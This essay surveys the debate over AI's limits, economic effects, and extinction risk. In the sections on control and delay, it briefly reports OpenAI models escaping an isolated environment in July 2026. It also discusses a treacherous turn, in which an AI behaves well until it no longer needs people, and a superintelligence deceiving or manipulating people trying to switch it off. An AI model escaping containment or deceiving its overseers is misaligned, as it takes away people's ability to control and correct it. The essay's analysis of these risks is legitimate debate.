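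In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the bolder claim that neural networks go wrong in situations unlike their training examples, and that making them bigger wouldn't fix this. He thought they needed to be combined with symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules, such as adding 1 to x whatever the value of x. That year he also offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on five things AI would not do by 2029. They included working as a cook in any kitchen, reliably writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug, and turning any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. Musk would have won if AI managed three of the five, but he didn't take the bet.

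Gary Marcus's claim in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall was wrong, since much more capable models appeared within a year. He has a better case for combining neural networks with symbolic tools. The leading systems now do this by writing and running programs and using proof checkers, which he counts as a vindication.

LeCun said in 2022 that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. His more general argument compares the amount of data that children and models learn from. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the eyes send the brain some 20 million bytes a second. That makes about 10¹⁵ bytes, 50 times as much as the text used to train the largest models of early 2024. The difference may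 help explain why robots lag behind chatbots. It doesn't show that thinking requires so much visual data, since children born blind learn to think too.

### Apple's puzzles

LeCun also argued that language models are bound to fail at long tasks because errors accumulate. If each step has a probability e of a fatal error, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting through n steps is (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

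In June 2025 Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published an experiment that seemed to show such a collapse. *The Illusion of Thinking* tested reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The researchers worried that models had already seen the answers to standard tests in training, so they used four puzzles that they could make harder in small steps, with a simulator to check every move. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

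On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds scored zero on hard ones. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models wrote out less reasoning, although they had room for more. Even giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

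LeCun's formula shows why a collapse need not mean that the reasoning was an illusion. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of success if each move is 99.9% reliable | If each move is 99.99% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 0.03% | 44% |

A model in the third column goes from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing, though its skill at each move stays the same. Most people would also make at least one mistake in a thousand moves.

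Alex Lawsen, who wrote a reply with help from Anthropic's Claude, found other faults. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the researchers marked the models wrong for not finding one. The solutions to the largest tower puzzles were too long for a model to write out, but models could write a short program that printed all the moves. Lawsen's reply, which began partly as a joke, had its own mistakes, and limits on output length can't explain all the failures. One model solved a tower puzzle that needed 31 moves but failed a solvable river crossing that needed 11. The Apple researchers suspected that it had seen few such crossings in training, which supports Marcus's point about unfamiliar problems.

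The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, was a much harder test. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If Claude had made one error in every million lines and could never correct any, the chance of a flawless proof would have been about 4 in 100 million by LeCun's formula. His arithmetic is right, but a system with a checker can find its errors and try again.

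Many researchers still doubt that current methods will lead to AGI. An AAAI panel surveyed 475 people, mostly researchers, for a report published in March 2025. Of these, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They may be right, but developers now rely more on training by trial and error, on tools and on teams of agents, so both sides could claim to have been right if AGI arrives. LeCun left Meta to build systems that learn how the physical world works and use that knowledge to plan. If he is right, AGI will come from a different kind of machine, but that is no reason to worry about it less.

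### From ability to effect

Some doubters had already stopped relying on limits to what AI can do. In a 2023 essay for *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that somebody had built a superintelligence. They argued that it would have reason to keep people alive because it would still need them to mine metals, make chips and run power stations. Automating all that would take a long time and give people many chances to intervene. This is a good argument against sudden extinction, but a machine that understood its dependence could behave well until the automation was finished, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

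Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who don't. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is only likely. Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts but reach different conclusions, while strong skeptics think such forecasts are worthless or not worth prioritising. Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can predict, and whether progress speeds up or levels off.

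Fisher and Severini give examples of failed forecasts from both camps. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal production and predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Theodore Modis, who thinks that growth always levels off, expected internet use to settle at around 72 per cent, but in the United States it has passed 90. Fisher and Severini conclude that people disagree mainly about history and philosophy, and much less about the technology. That is fair for forecasts about 2050, but evidence has settled many narrower claims, such as LeCun's claim about the table.

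Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the industrial revolution but think its effects will take decades to unfold, so they fit neither camp well. They set out this view in "AI as Normal Technology", which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

"AI as Normal Technology" separates steps that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model, which gives AI new capabilities. Companies then turn those capabilities into products, which some people start using. Finally, organisations, laws and habits adapt. This last step is the slowest and brings most of the benefit.

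"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main example. Factory owners first swapped their steam engines for electric motors and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years after Edison's first power station, once owners had rebuilt factories around the assembly line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

"AI as Normal Technology" gives several reasons to expect similar delays with AI. Developers can't let a product learn quickly from its mistakes if the mistakes hurt people. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, needed three hours of playing itself to surpass every human at chess, as *Lab vs. Life* recounts, whereas self-driving cars took two decades. Tests can also mislead. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had done well in the company's own trials, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds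 of cases. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do because they suspect sepsis.

People can also have access to AI without using it much. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. If it saved a quarter of the time in those hours, as the essay's figures imply, productivity would rise by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent.

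The comparison with electricity may fail in one respect, because AI, unlike a motor, can help redesign the factory. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the obstacles would remain even if AI were cleverer, since its adoption would still have to wait for clinical trials, new laws and the consent of customers. This seems right about medicine, but less so about software, which has few regulators.

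Some critics object to the word "normal". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* argues that it is the wrong word for a gradual path to machines that could replace people in much of what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) partly agrees, saying that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that *AI as Normal Technology* is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, though that would not make it false.

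### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can stay in control of AI. Wladawsky-Berger notes that they distinguish a system's capability from its power. Capability is roughly what a system can do, and power is how much it can change in the world. Power depends partly on what people give the system access to, so they can limit it while capability grows. For example, after automated trading contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor claim that control without alignment is possible and "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

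"AI as Normal Technology" relies on limiting the power of AI systems. That approach looks too confident after July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment that was supposed to limit them in this way. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the escape was an ordinary security failure, which better engineering can fix. But a leading AI company failed to prevent it, and competition gives companies a reason to grant their systems more power.

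In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan gives a second answer, which moves the argument from what AI can do to what people should allow. He argues that if AIs come to own companies and hire and fire people, the result is already dystopian, whether or not their goals match ours. He concludes that society should forbid such uses instead of hoping that alignment will make them safe.

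Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about slow adoption also gives little reassurance about misuse. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted their economic argument but not their view of the risks. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they agreed that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adapt. The danger then depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. They would rather strengthen defences, for instance by paying people to report software flaws and screening orders for synthetic DNA, than restrict which models companies may release.

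### What would count against them

According to the guide, a breakthrough in AI's abilities shouldn't make anyone doubt the view in *AI as Normal Technology*, because that view predicts slow effects even if abilities grow quickly. This makes it hard to refute with a theorem or a benchmark. But *AI as Normal Technology* also makes two testable predictions, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. There is now some evidence against the prediction about persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, though giving to charity is only a mild case of acting against one's interests.

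The guide also says in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. By July 2026 Narayanan was giving this caveat more prominence, saying that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, perhaps from self-improvement. He said he took that possibility seriously but was not very worried about it.

Narayanan is calm partly because AI does best when a computer can check the answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The people who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, though two papers are a small sample. In the same talk, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere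 near the "Eureka moments" of great scientists. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came four months later. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, and Lean could check each step, so the proof fits Narayanan's distinction. But it counts heavily against the idea that creative work in mathematics is far beyond AI.

### Ability and output in late 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that benchmarks such as bar exams show little about real work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, partly addresses that complaint. It measures how often AI agents do at least as well as professionals on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, which still falls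 short on most projects.

Reliability has improved less than ability. An agent that is right 70 per cent of the time might always succeed at the same 70 per cent of tasks, so a company could safely give it those. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30 per cent of the time, so somebody would have to check everything. Narayanan's team found that reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points over about two years, while accuracy rose sharply.

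In programming, a large gain in ability can produce a much smaller gain in output. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 per cent more software releases. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) reports that coding activity rose by up to 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent, but that downloads didn't rise to match.

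Narayanan and Kapoor explain the gap by dividing the work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and testing and taking responsibility for it. Narayanan estimates that writing the code is perhaps a third of the total. If AI makes that part eight times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the job takes 2/3 + 1/24, or about 71 per cent, of the original time, and output rises by about 41 per cent. Even if writing the code took no time, output would rise by only 50 per cent. The observed 30 per cent is close to what they would expect.

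They go further and say that better AI alone won't speed up the other two-thirds. This claim is less convincing, because many of the projects in the Remote Labor Index require judgment about what a client wants, and agents are quickly getting better at those projects. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that when AI can make a decision, people move on to harder ones, and that society can insist on human responsibility. The first reply would be hard to refute, and the second depends on what people choose to do.

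Productivity in the wider economy has not jumped yet. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026). That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years. This fits the prediction of slow effects, but it is weak evidence about the future, because someone who expects a sudden change in 2030 would also expect ordinary growth now. If AI saves a quarter of the time wherever people use it, its share of all work hours would have to rise by about eight percentage points in a single year to add two points to that year's growth. A rise that large, if it were visible in the output figures, would be strong evidence against the prediction of slow effects.

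Narayanan now agrees that, in one sense, AGI is already here. He thinks existing models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without improving further, once people overcome the obstacles to using them. Dreyfus had doubted that machines could do such work at all.

Predictions of strict limits on what language models can do have failed, while the disputes about understanding and method remain unresolved. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that economic change lags well behind AI's abilities still holds. Their claim that AI is fairly easy to control does not follow from the first and looks weaker than it did in 2025.

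## The charge that extinction talk serves AI's makers

Narayanan and Kapoor question how quickly AI will change society. Other critics ask who benefits when people believe AI could wipe out humanity, and they usually answer that the companies building it do. They make three distinct claims: talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI already does, it advertises the companies' products, and it spreads a transhumanist ideology. All three claims could be true even if the danger is real.

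### Distraction from present harms

In May 2023 leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The editors of *Nature* soon urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), James O'Sullivan points to the people who lose out. Handheld devices set the routes of workers in Amazon's warehouses and monitor their bathroom breaks. Moderators, mostly in poorer countries, suffer trauma from viewing the violent material that AI systems learn to filter. O'Sullivan thinks politicians care more about machines that don't exist yet. President Biden's executive order on AI mentioned discrimination and labour, but placed its strictest requirements on developers of very large models. Britain set up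 a taskforce on extreme risks.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke the distraction argument into steps, asking whether each bad effect that critics attribute to extinction talk happens, whether the talk causes it, and whether it draws attention away from present harms. They found little evidence for most of these steps. They cited Biden's order as counterevidence because it also dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. And California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

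The order supports both sides, since a government can mention a harm without doing much about it. California is better evidence because Newsom had both kinds of bill to sign or veto. A critic who judges arguments by whom they benefit would discount this paper because Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development, but anyone can check which bills Newsom signed.

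In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the idea on 10,800 people in three experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The table shows how far the ratings from people who read about extinction were above or below the control group's for each item.

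| Item and scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The asterisks mark results that were not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The correction matters because they registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 effects were absent, testing each at the usual 5 per cent level would still produce three or four significant results by chance.

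One result favours the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference disappeared in the larger third experiment, where every group thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to do so.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. It is weaker evidence about institutions. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another, but legislatures and foundations have to divide limited time and money among risks.

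*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), written for the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, reports that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. Loi and colleagues say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to *longtermism*, which they define as the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. If 10¹⁶ people might live in the future, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion saves 10,000 lives on average. By this arithmetic, that reduction outweighs a hospital that saves 1,000 people, and it outweighs anyone's rights. Loi and colleagues add that the probabilities are only opinions, which the calculation makes look like measurements.

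Their objection is strong when the probability of disaster is tiny. But Brennan points out in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that most people who work on AI risk don't think it is. The median AI researcher in Grace's surveys put it at 5 per cent. At that probability, the expected loss is 400 million of the eight billion people alive now, which matters even without counting future generations. At one in a billion, the expected loss is eight people, and the case for making AI risk the top priority would depend on the far future. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how likely the disaster is. Nobody can measure this probability, but that doesn't make it small.

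Money spent on AI safety did not necessarily come from work on present harms, either. Brennan notes that the movement's large donors also fund charities that help people now. If AI risk had not concerned them, they might have spent more on malaria or pandemics and still nothing on warehouse workers.

Some critics argue that the real danger is human carelessness and malice. Society has reason to reduce those anyway, they say, so it needn't spend much on studying superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues answer that people may need to study the extreme cases to learn which kinds of carelessness would be fatal. And if every possible disaster counts as human failure, nobody can use the argument to decide what to do.

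The break-ins of July 2026 make it harder to separate carelessness, present harms and loss of control, since they involved all three.

### Advertising by warning

A company that says its product might end the world also implies that the product is extremely powerful. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* (2025) argues that the promise of AGI keeps investment flowing into chips and data centres, and that warnings about extinction help by making flawed systems look all-powerful. The warnings also encourage an arms race with China, which gives governments a reason to support the largest American companies. The institute notes that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits.

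O'Sullivan thinks the same story helps explain why investors pay so much for companies with no steady profits, since ordinary business measures may seem irrelevant to a company building "humanity's last invention". He also recalls that in November 2023 OpenAI's board tried to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman came back. O'Sullivan concludes that business took priority over the company's talk of saving humanity once the two conflicted.

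Loi and colleagues add that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to worry about, because its profits continue if AI stays under control and won't matter if humanity dies out. A rule against discriminatory software, by contrast, would affect the business now.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that AI companies would promote fear of extinction for their own benefit. Tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, and frightening people invites regulation. Spending on generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was spreading, but they think ChatGPT caused both. They also cite a 2024 complaint in which whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to keep staff from telling regulators about risks. The complaint is weaker evidence, because a company could benefit from vague warnings about future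 AI while hiding specific faults in its current products.

A wish to advertise also can't explain where the warnings came from, since Turing, Wiener and Good had no AI products to sell. At most, it explains why companies repeat those warnings.

A speaker's motive affects how strongly a warning counts as evidence. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is extremely dangerous. You expect an executive to warn about it 90 per cent of the time if it is, and 80 per cent of the time if it isn't, because warnings are good for business. His warning should then raise your estimate only to about 11 per cent. If a researcher with nothing to gain is just as likely to warn of a real danger but would give a false warning only 30 per cent of the time, her warning should raise it to 25 per cent. The executive's motive makes his warning nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the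 danger any less likely.

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies supported a slowdown within days of each other. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) describes how the public divided into people who believed them, people who thought it was a trick, and people who didn't know. It proposes a fourth position, that the executives may be trying to fool everyone and AI may also kill everyone.

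One way to test the claim that these warnings are advertising is to ask whether those who gave them lost anything by doing so. Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved a model that fell short in its alignment tests. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

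A sceptic can reply that six weeks is a short delay to accept for a reputation for caution, and that a slowdown affecting everybody would protect the companies already in front. Both points are fair, but neither explains Coxon or the backlash that followed. In November the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, organised another that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", which is publicity no company would want. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reports that the statement came as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

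### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further, arguing that an ideology explains why companies want to build AGI. In a 2024 paper they named it TESCREAL, an acronym for seven movements. The first two are transhumanism and Extropianism. Singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon, and cosmists hope new kinds of minds will spread through space. Rationalists, a community Yudkowsky founded, try to reason better. Effective altruists use evidence to do as much good as possible, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

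Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, explains how Gebru and Torres connect the seven movements. They read the movements' own writings, traced funding between organisations and consulted histories of eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Twentieth-century eugenicists first developed transhumanism. Gebru and Torres found that the movements share many members and rich donors, expect either paradise or doom, and care a great deal about IQ. They conclude that the old prejudices survive in the push for AGI. DAIR, Gebru's institute, charges in its own *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the builders centralise power and use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.

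The paper also contains an engineering argument that doesn't depend on its historical claims. Engineers can test a system with a definite purpose because they know what it should and shouldn't do, but nobody can write a complete set of tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore want developers to build systems for well-defined tasks.

In *Effective Altruism*, Gleiberman (2023) gives the most detailed account of how transhumanism became respectable and calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse" for it. The Extropians of the 1990s were libertarians who were open about their enthusiasm. In a 2002 strategy document, the transhumanist James Hughes advised the movement to drop its "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and promise that new technologies would be safe and fairly distributed. Gleiberman argues that talk of existential risk worked even better, because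 transhumanists could admit the dangers of AI before anyone else raised them while still pressing for its development.

She is right that the aims barely changed, and Taillandier's history also treats the utopias and the warnings as parts of one movement. But the dates don't fit the idea that transhumanists took up safety as a public relations strategy. Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, a year before Hughes gave his advice. Yudkowsky also later admitted that his first plan would have killed everyone, which he is unlikely to have invented for publicity.

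Gleiberman also finds it somewhat paradoxical to fear a technology and want it built. She relies mainly on a 2003 paper in which Bostrom estimated that settling our local group of galaxy clusters one second sooner would add more than 10²⁹ lives. He nevertheless concluded that safety matters more than speed. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 per cent of that future, and so would a rise of one percentage point in the risk of extinction. Anyone who accepts this reasoning should be willing to wait millions of years to make the technology a little safer. Finding that absurd is a good reason to object to Bostrom's ethics, but it doesn't show that he contradicts himself.

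Brennan accepts that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions they rarely state, for example that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. But the label groups Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay would cause deaths. It is useful for describing what they have in common, but it doesn't explain what they disagree about. And many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

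The history can't settle whether AI is dangerous, either. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the idea of statistical correlation, which researchers now use to expose biased algorithms. But the ideology does affect how people judge whether advanced AI would be *good*. Someone who hopes that digital minds will fill the galaxy may welcome a future that most people would find appalling.

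### Money, institutes and the press

These critics have an explanation for why a fringe worry reached parliaments. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, notes that the study of existential risk gained institutes, public attention and technology industry money in the first two decades of this century, mostly before ChatGPT. O'Sullivan describes universities that need industry funding opening AI safety centres, young researchers going where the funding is, and journalists treating each better chatbot as a step towards AGI. Loi and colleagues trace one route into government, an Open Philanthropy fellowship that placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich then became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence of access, but not that Katz changed anybody's mind.

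Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for similar influences in academic work. They searched two databases in September 2024, which returned 233 results, and ended up with 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. Hardly any discussed what advanced AI would depend on, such as chips, investment and politics. Many treated AI as improving by itself, and some assumed without argument that it would become conscious.

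That is a fair criticism of those papers, but the search left out the blogs and reports where much of the debate took place. Bareis and colleagues also group people too loosely. They say that Andreessen helped bring the existential risk agenda into American policymaking, although he opposes that agenda. They also attribute to both Hanson and Yudkowsky the view that advanced AI depends mainly on one unprecedented idea, a view Hanson disputed throughout their 2008 debate.

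The median estimate in Grace's surveys stayed at 5 per cent as funding grew, but it should have risen if funding had created the worry. Money and institutes probably influenced who spoke and who was heard more than they influenced what researchers believed.

O'Sullivan also argues that companies benefit from a forecast that always puts AGI five to 20 years away, near enough to attract investment and far enough to avoid accountability. That was a reasonable suspicion for most of the field's history, but researchers' forecasts have recently moved closer. He warned that people who accept AGI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it, but within a year people were asking that question more loudly than ever.

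### Critics who want a ban

Some critics now agree with the people they criticise about what to do. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres attacks Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a halt to work on superintelligence. Torres quotes a 2024 report from their institute, which said that never building such machines "would be tragic", and accuses them of hiding this view from their readers. Torres agrees with them that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but does not agree that one is close.

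Torres wants a *permanent* ban, arguing that nobody could control a machine that continually rewrote itself, and that even a controlled superintelligence would lead to digital successors replacing humanity, an outcome Torres believes Yudkowsky wants. Brennan complains that Torres criticises Yudkowsky for being willing to enforce a ban militarily but doesn't say how else to enforce one.

Pinker, who had long thought such fears overblown, made a similar recommendation in 2019. If a doomsday computer is the worry, he wrote, "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues discuss the decision not to build as one of several checkpoints at which people could supposedly stop a superintelligence. They have little faith in the later ones, such as cutting off its resources or switching it off, because by then it could deceive or manipulate the people in charge. If they are right, the decision about whether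 to build it matters most.

The distraction claim has not held up as an account of public opinion, and nobody has shown that it is true of laws or funding. The advertising claim holds only as a reason to discount what executives say. The TESCREAL thesis is partly right about what some of AI's builders hope for, but it isn't evidence about whether they will be able to control what they build.

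## Whether anyone should build it: from the 2023 pause letter to the disputes of 2026

In 2000 Joy asked scientists to give up whole fields of research, and almost nobody joined him. Since 2023 many thousands of people have signed narrower demands to stop building AI much more powerful than today's. Their opponents say that delay would lead to deaths, or that somebody worse would build the machines instead, but seldom that such machines are impossible.

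### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. It called on all laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023), and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't agree quickly. The letter said the pause must be verifiable but, as Fortune (2023) noted, didn't explain how to verify it.

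The early signatories included Bengio, Russell, Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to The Decoder. Three researchers from DeepMind had signed, but nobody from OpenAI. Marcus signed a year after declaring that deep learning was hitting a wall, so signing didn't require believing that superintelligence was close. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk launched his own AI company that year.

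In May 2023, a one-sentence statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, though none had signed the pause letter. The statement was easier for them to sign because it didn't call for any work to stop.

Yudkowsky had refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. He and Soares made their full case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that developers can't choose an AI's goals precisely because they grow it through training instead of designing it. A superintelligence would therefore pursue goals that nobody intended, and keeping people alive would hardly ever be the best way to achieve them. It could also overcome any resistance. They add that engineers normally learn from failed attempts, but couldn't learn from this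 failure because it would kill everyone.

They want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that their treaty would have no end date, even though they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps with the help of genetically engineered geniuses.

The weakest part of their case is its near certainty. If the claims about unintended goals, conflict with people and irresistible power each had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before, the chance that all three are true would be about 51 per cent. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) similarly puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent. Someone who accepts a much lower figure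 could still want a ban.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that people can build it "safely and controllably". Its more than 50,000 signatories included five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that this was not a call for a temporary pause like the one in 2023.

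The 2025 statement shifted the burden of proof to the laboratories, which would have to persuade scientists and the public before they could start building superintelligence. Under the 2023 letter, they could have resumed work after six months unless somebody persuaded them not to. The 2025 statement does not restrict less capable AI, which helps to explain why such a wide range of people signed it. But nobody can say exactly which training run would produce a superintelligence, and a determined minority of scientists could prevent a consensus indefinitely.

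Many ordinary people seem to agree with the signatories. In an American poll quoted by a commenter on plex's post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. Such a question leaves out what people might lose by waiting.

### What a year's delay would cost

The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023) that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die by preventing the AI that would have saved them is "a form of murder". He did not count the deaths that building AI too quickly might cause, and he listed existential risk among the ideas he considered enemies of progress.

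Bostrom counts both the deaths superintelligence could cause and those it could prevent. He compares humanity to a heart patient who could die in surgery but will certainly die without it. If superintelligence reduced everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live another 1,400 years on average, instead of 40. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it now rather than never would increase life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or x is below about 97 per cent. If people would live only another 60 years with superintelligence, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

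Most people who want to stop would allow superintelligence eventually, so asking how long to wait is more useful than asking whether to build it. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. With 8.2 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths. If superintelligence would end all other deaths, a year's delay would lead to 62 million deaths, and it would have to lower extinction risk by 62/82, or about 0.76, percentage points to prevent as many.

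The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Deaths that superintelligence would prevent | Who counts | Lives lost to a year's delay | Lives lost per point of risk | Break-even, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | People alive now | 62 million | 82 million | 0.76 |
| Half | People alive now | 31 million | 82 million | 0.38 |
| A tenth | People alive now | 6.2 million | 82 million | 0.08 |
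| All | Also 13 billion born in the next century | 62 million | 212 million | 0.29 |
| All | Also a trillion future people | 62 million | 10.1 billion | 0.006 |

This count would change little if the cures took ten years to develop, because a year's delay would still make each of them a year late. How long the people saved would live matters more. If AI cured diseases without stopping ageing, those people might gain ten years each on average, while extinction would take 40 years from everybody. Measured in years of life, the break-even in the top row falls to (62 × 10)/(82 × 40), or about 0.19 points.

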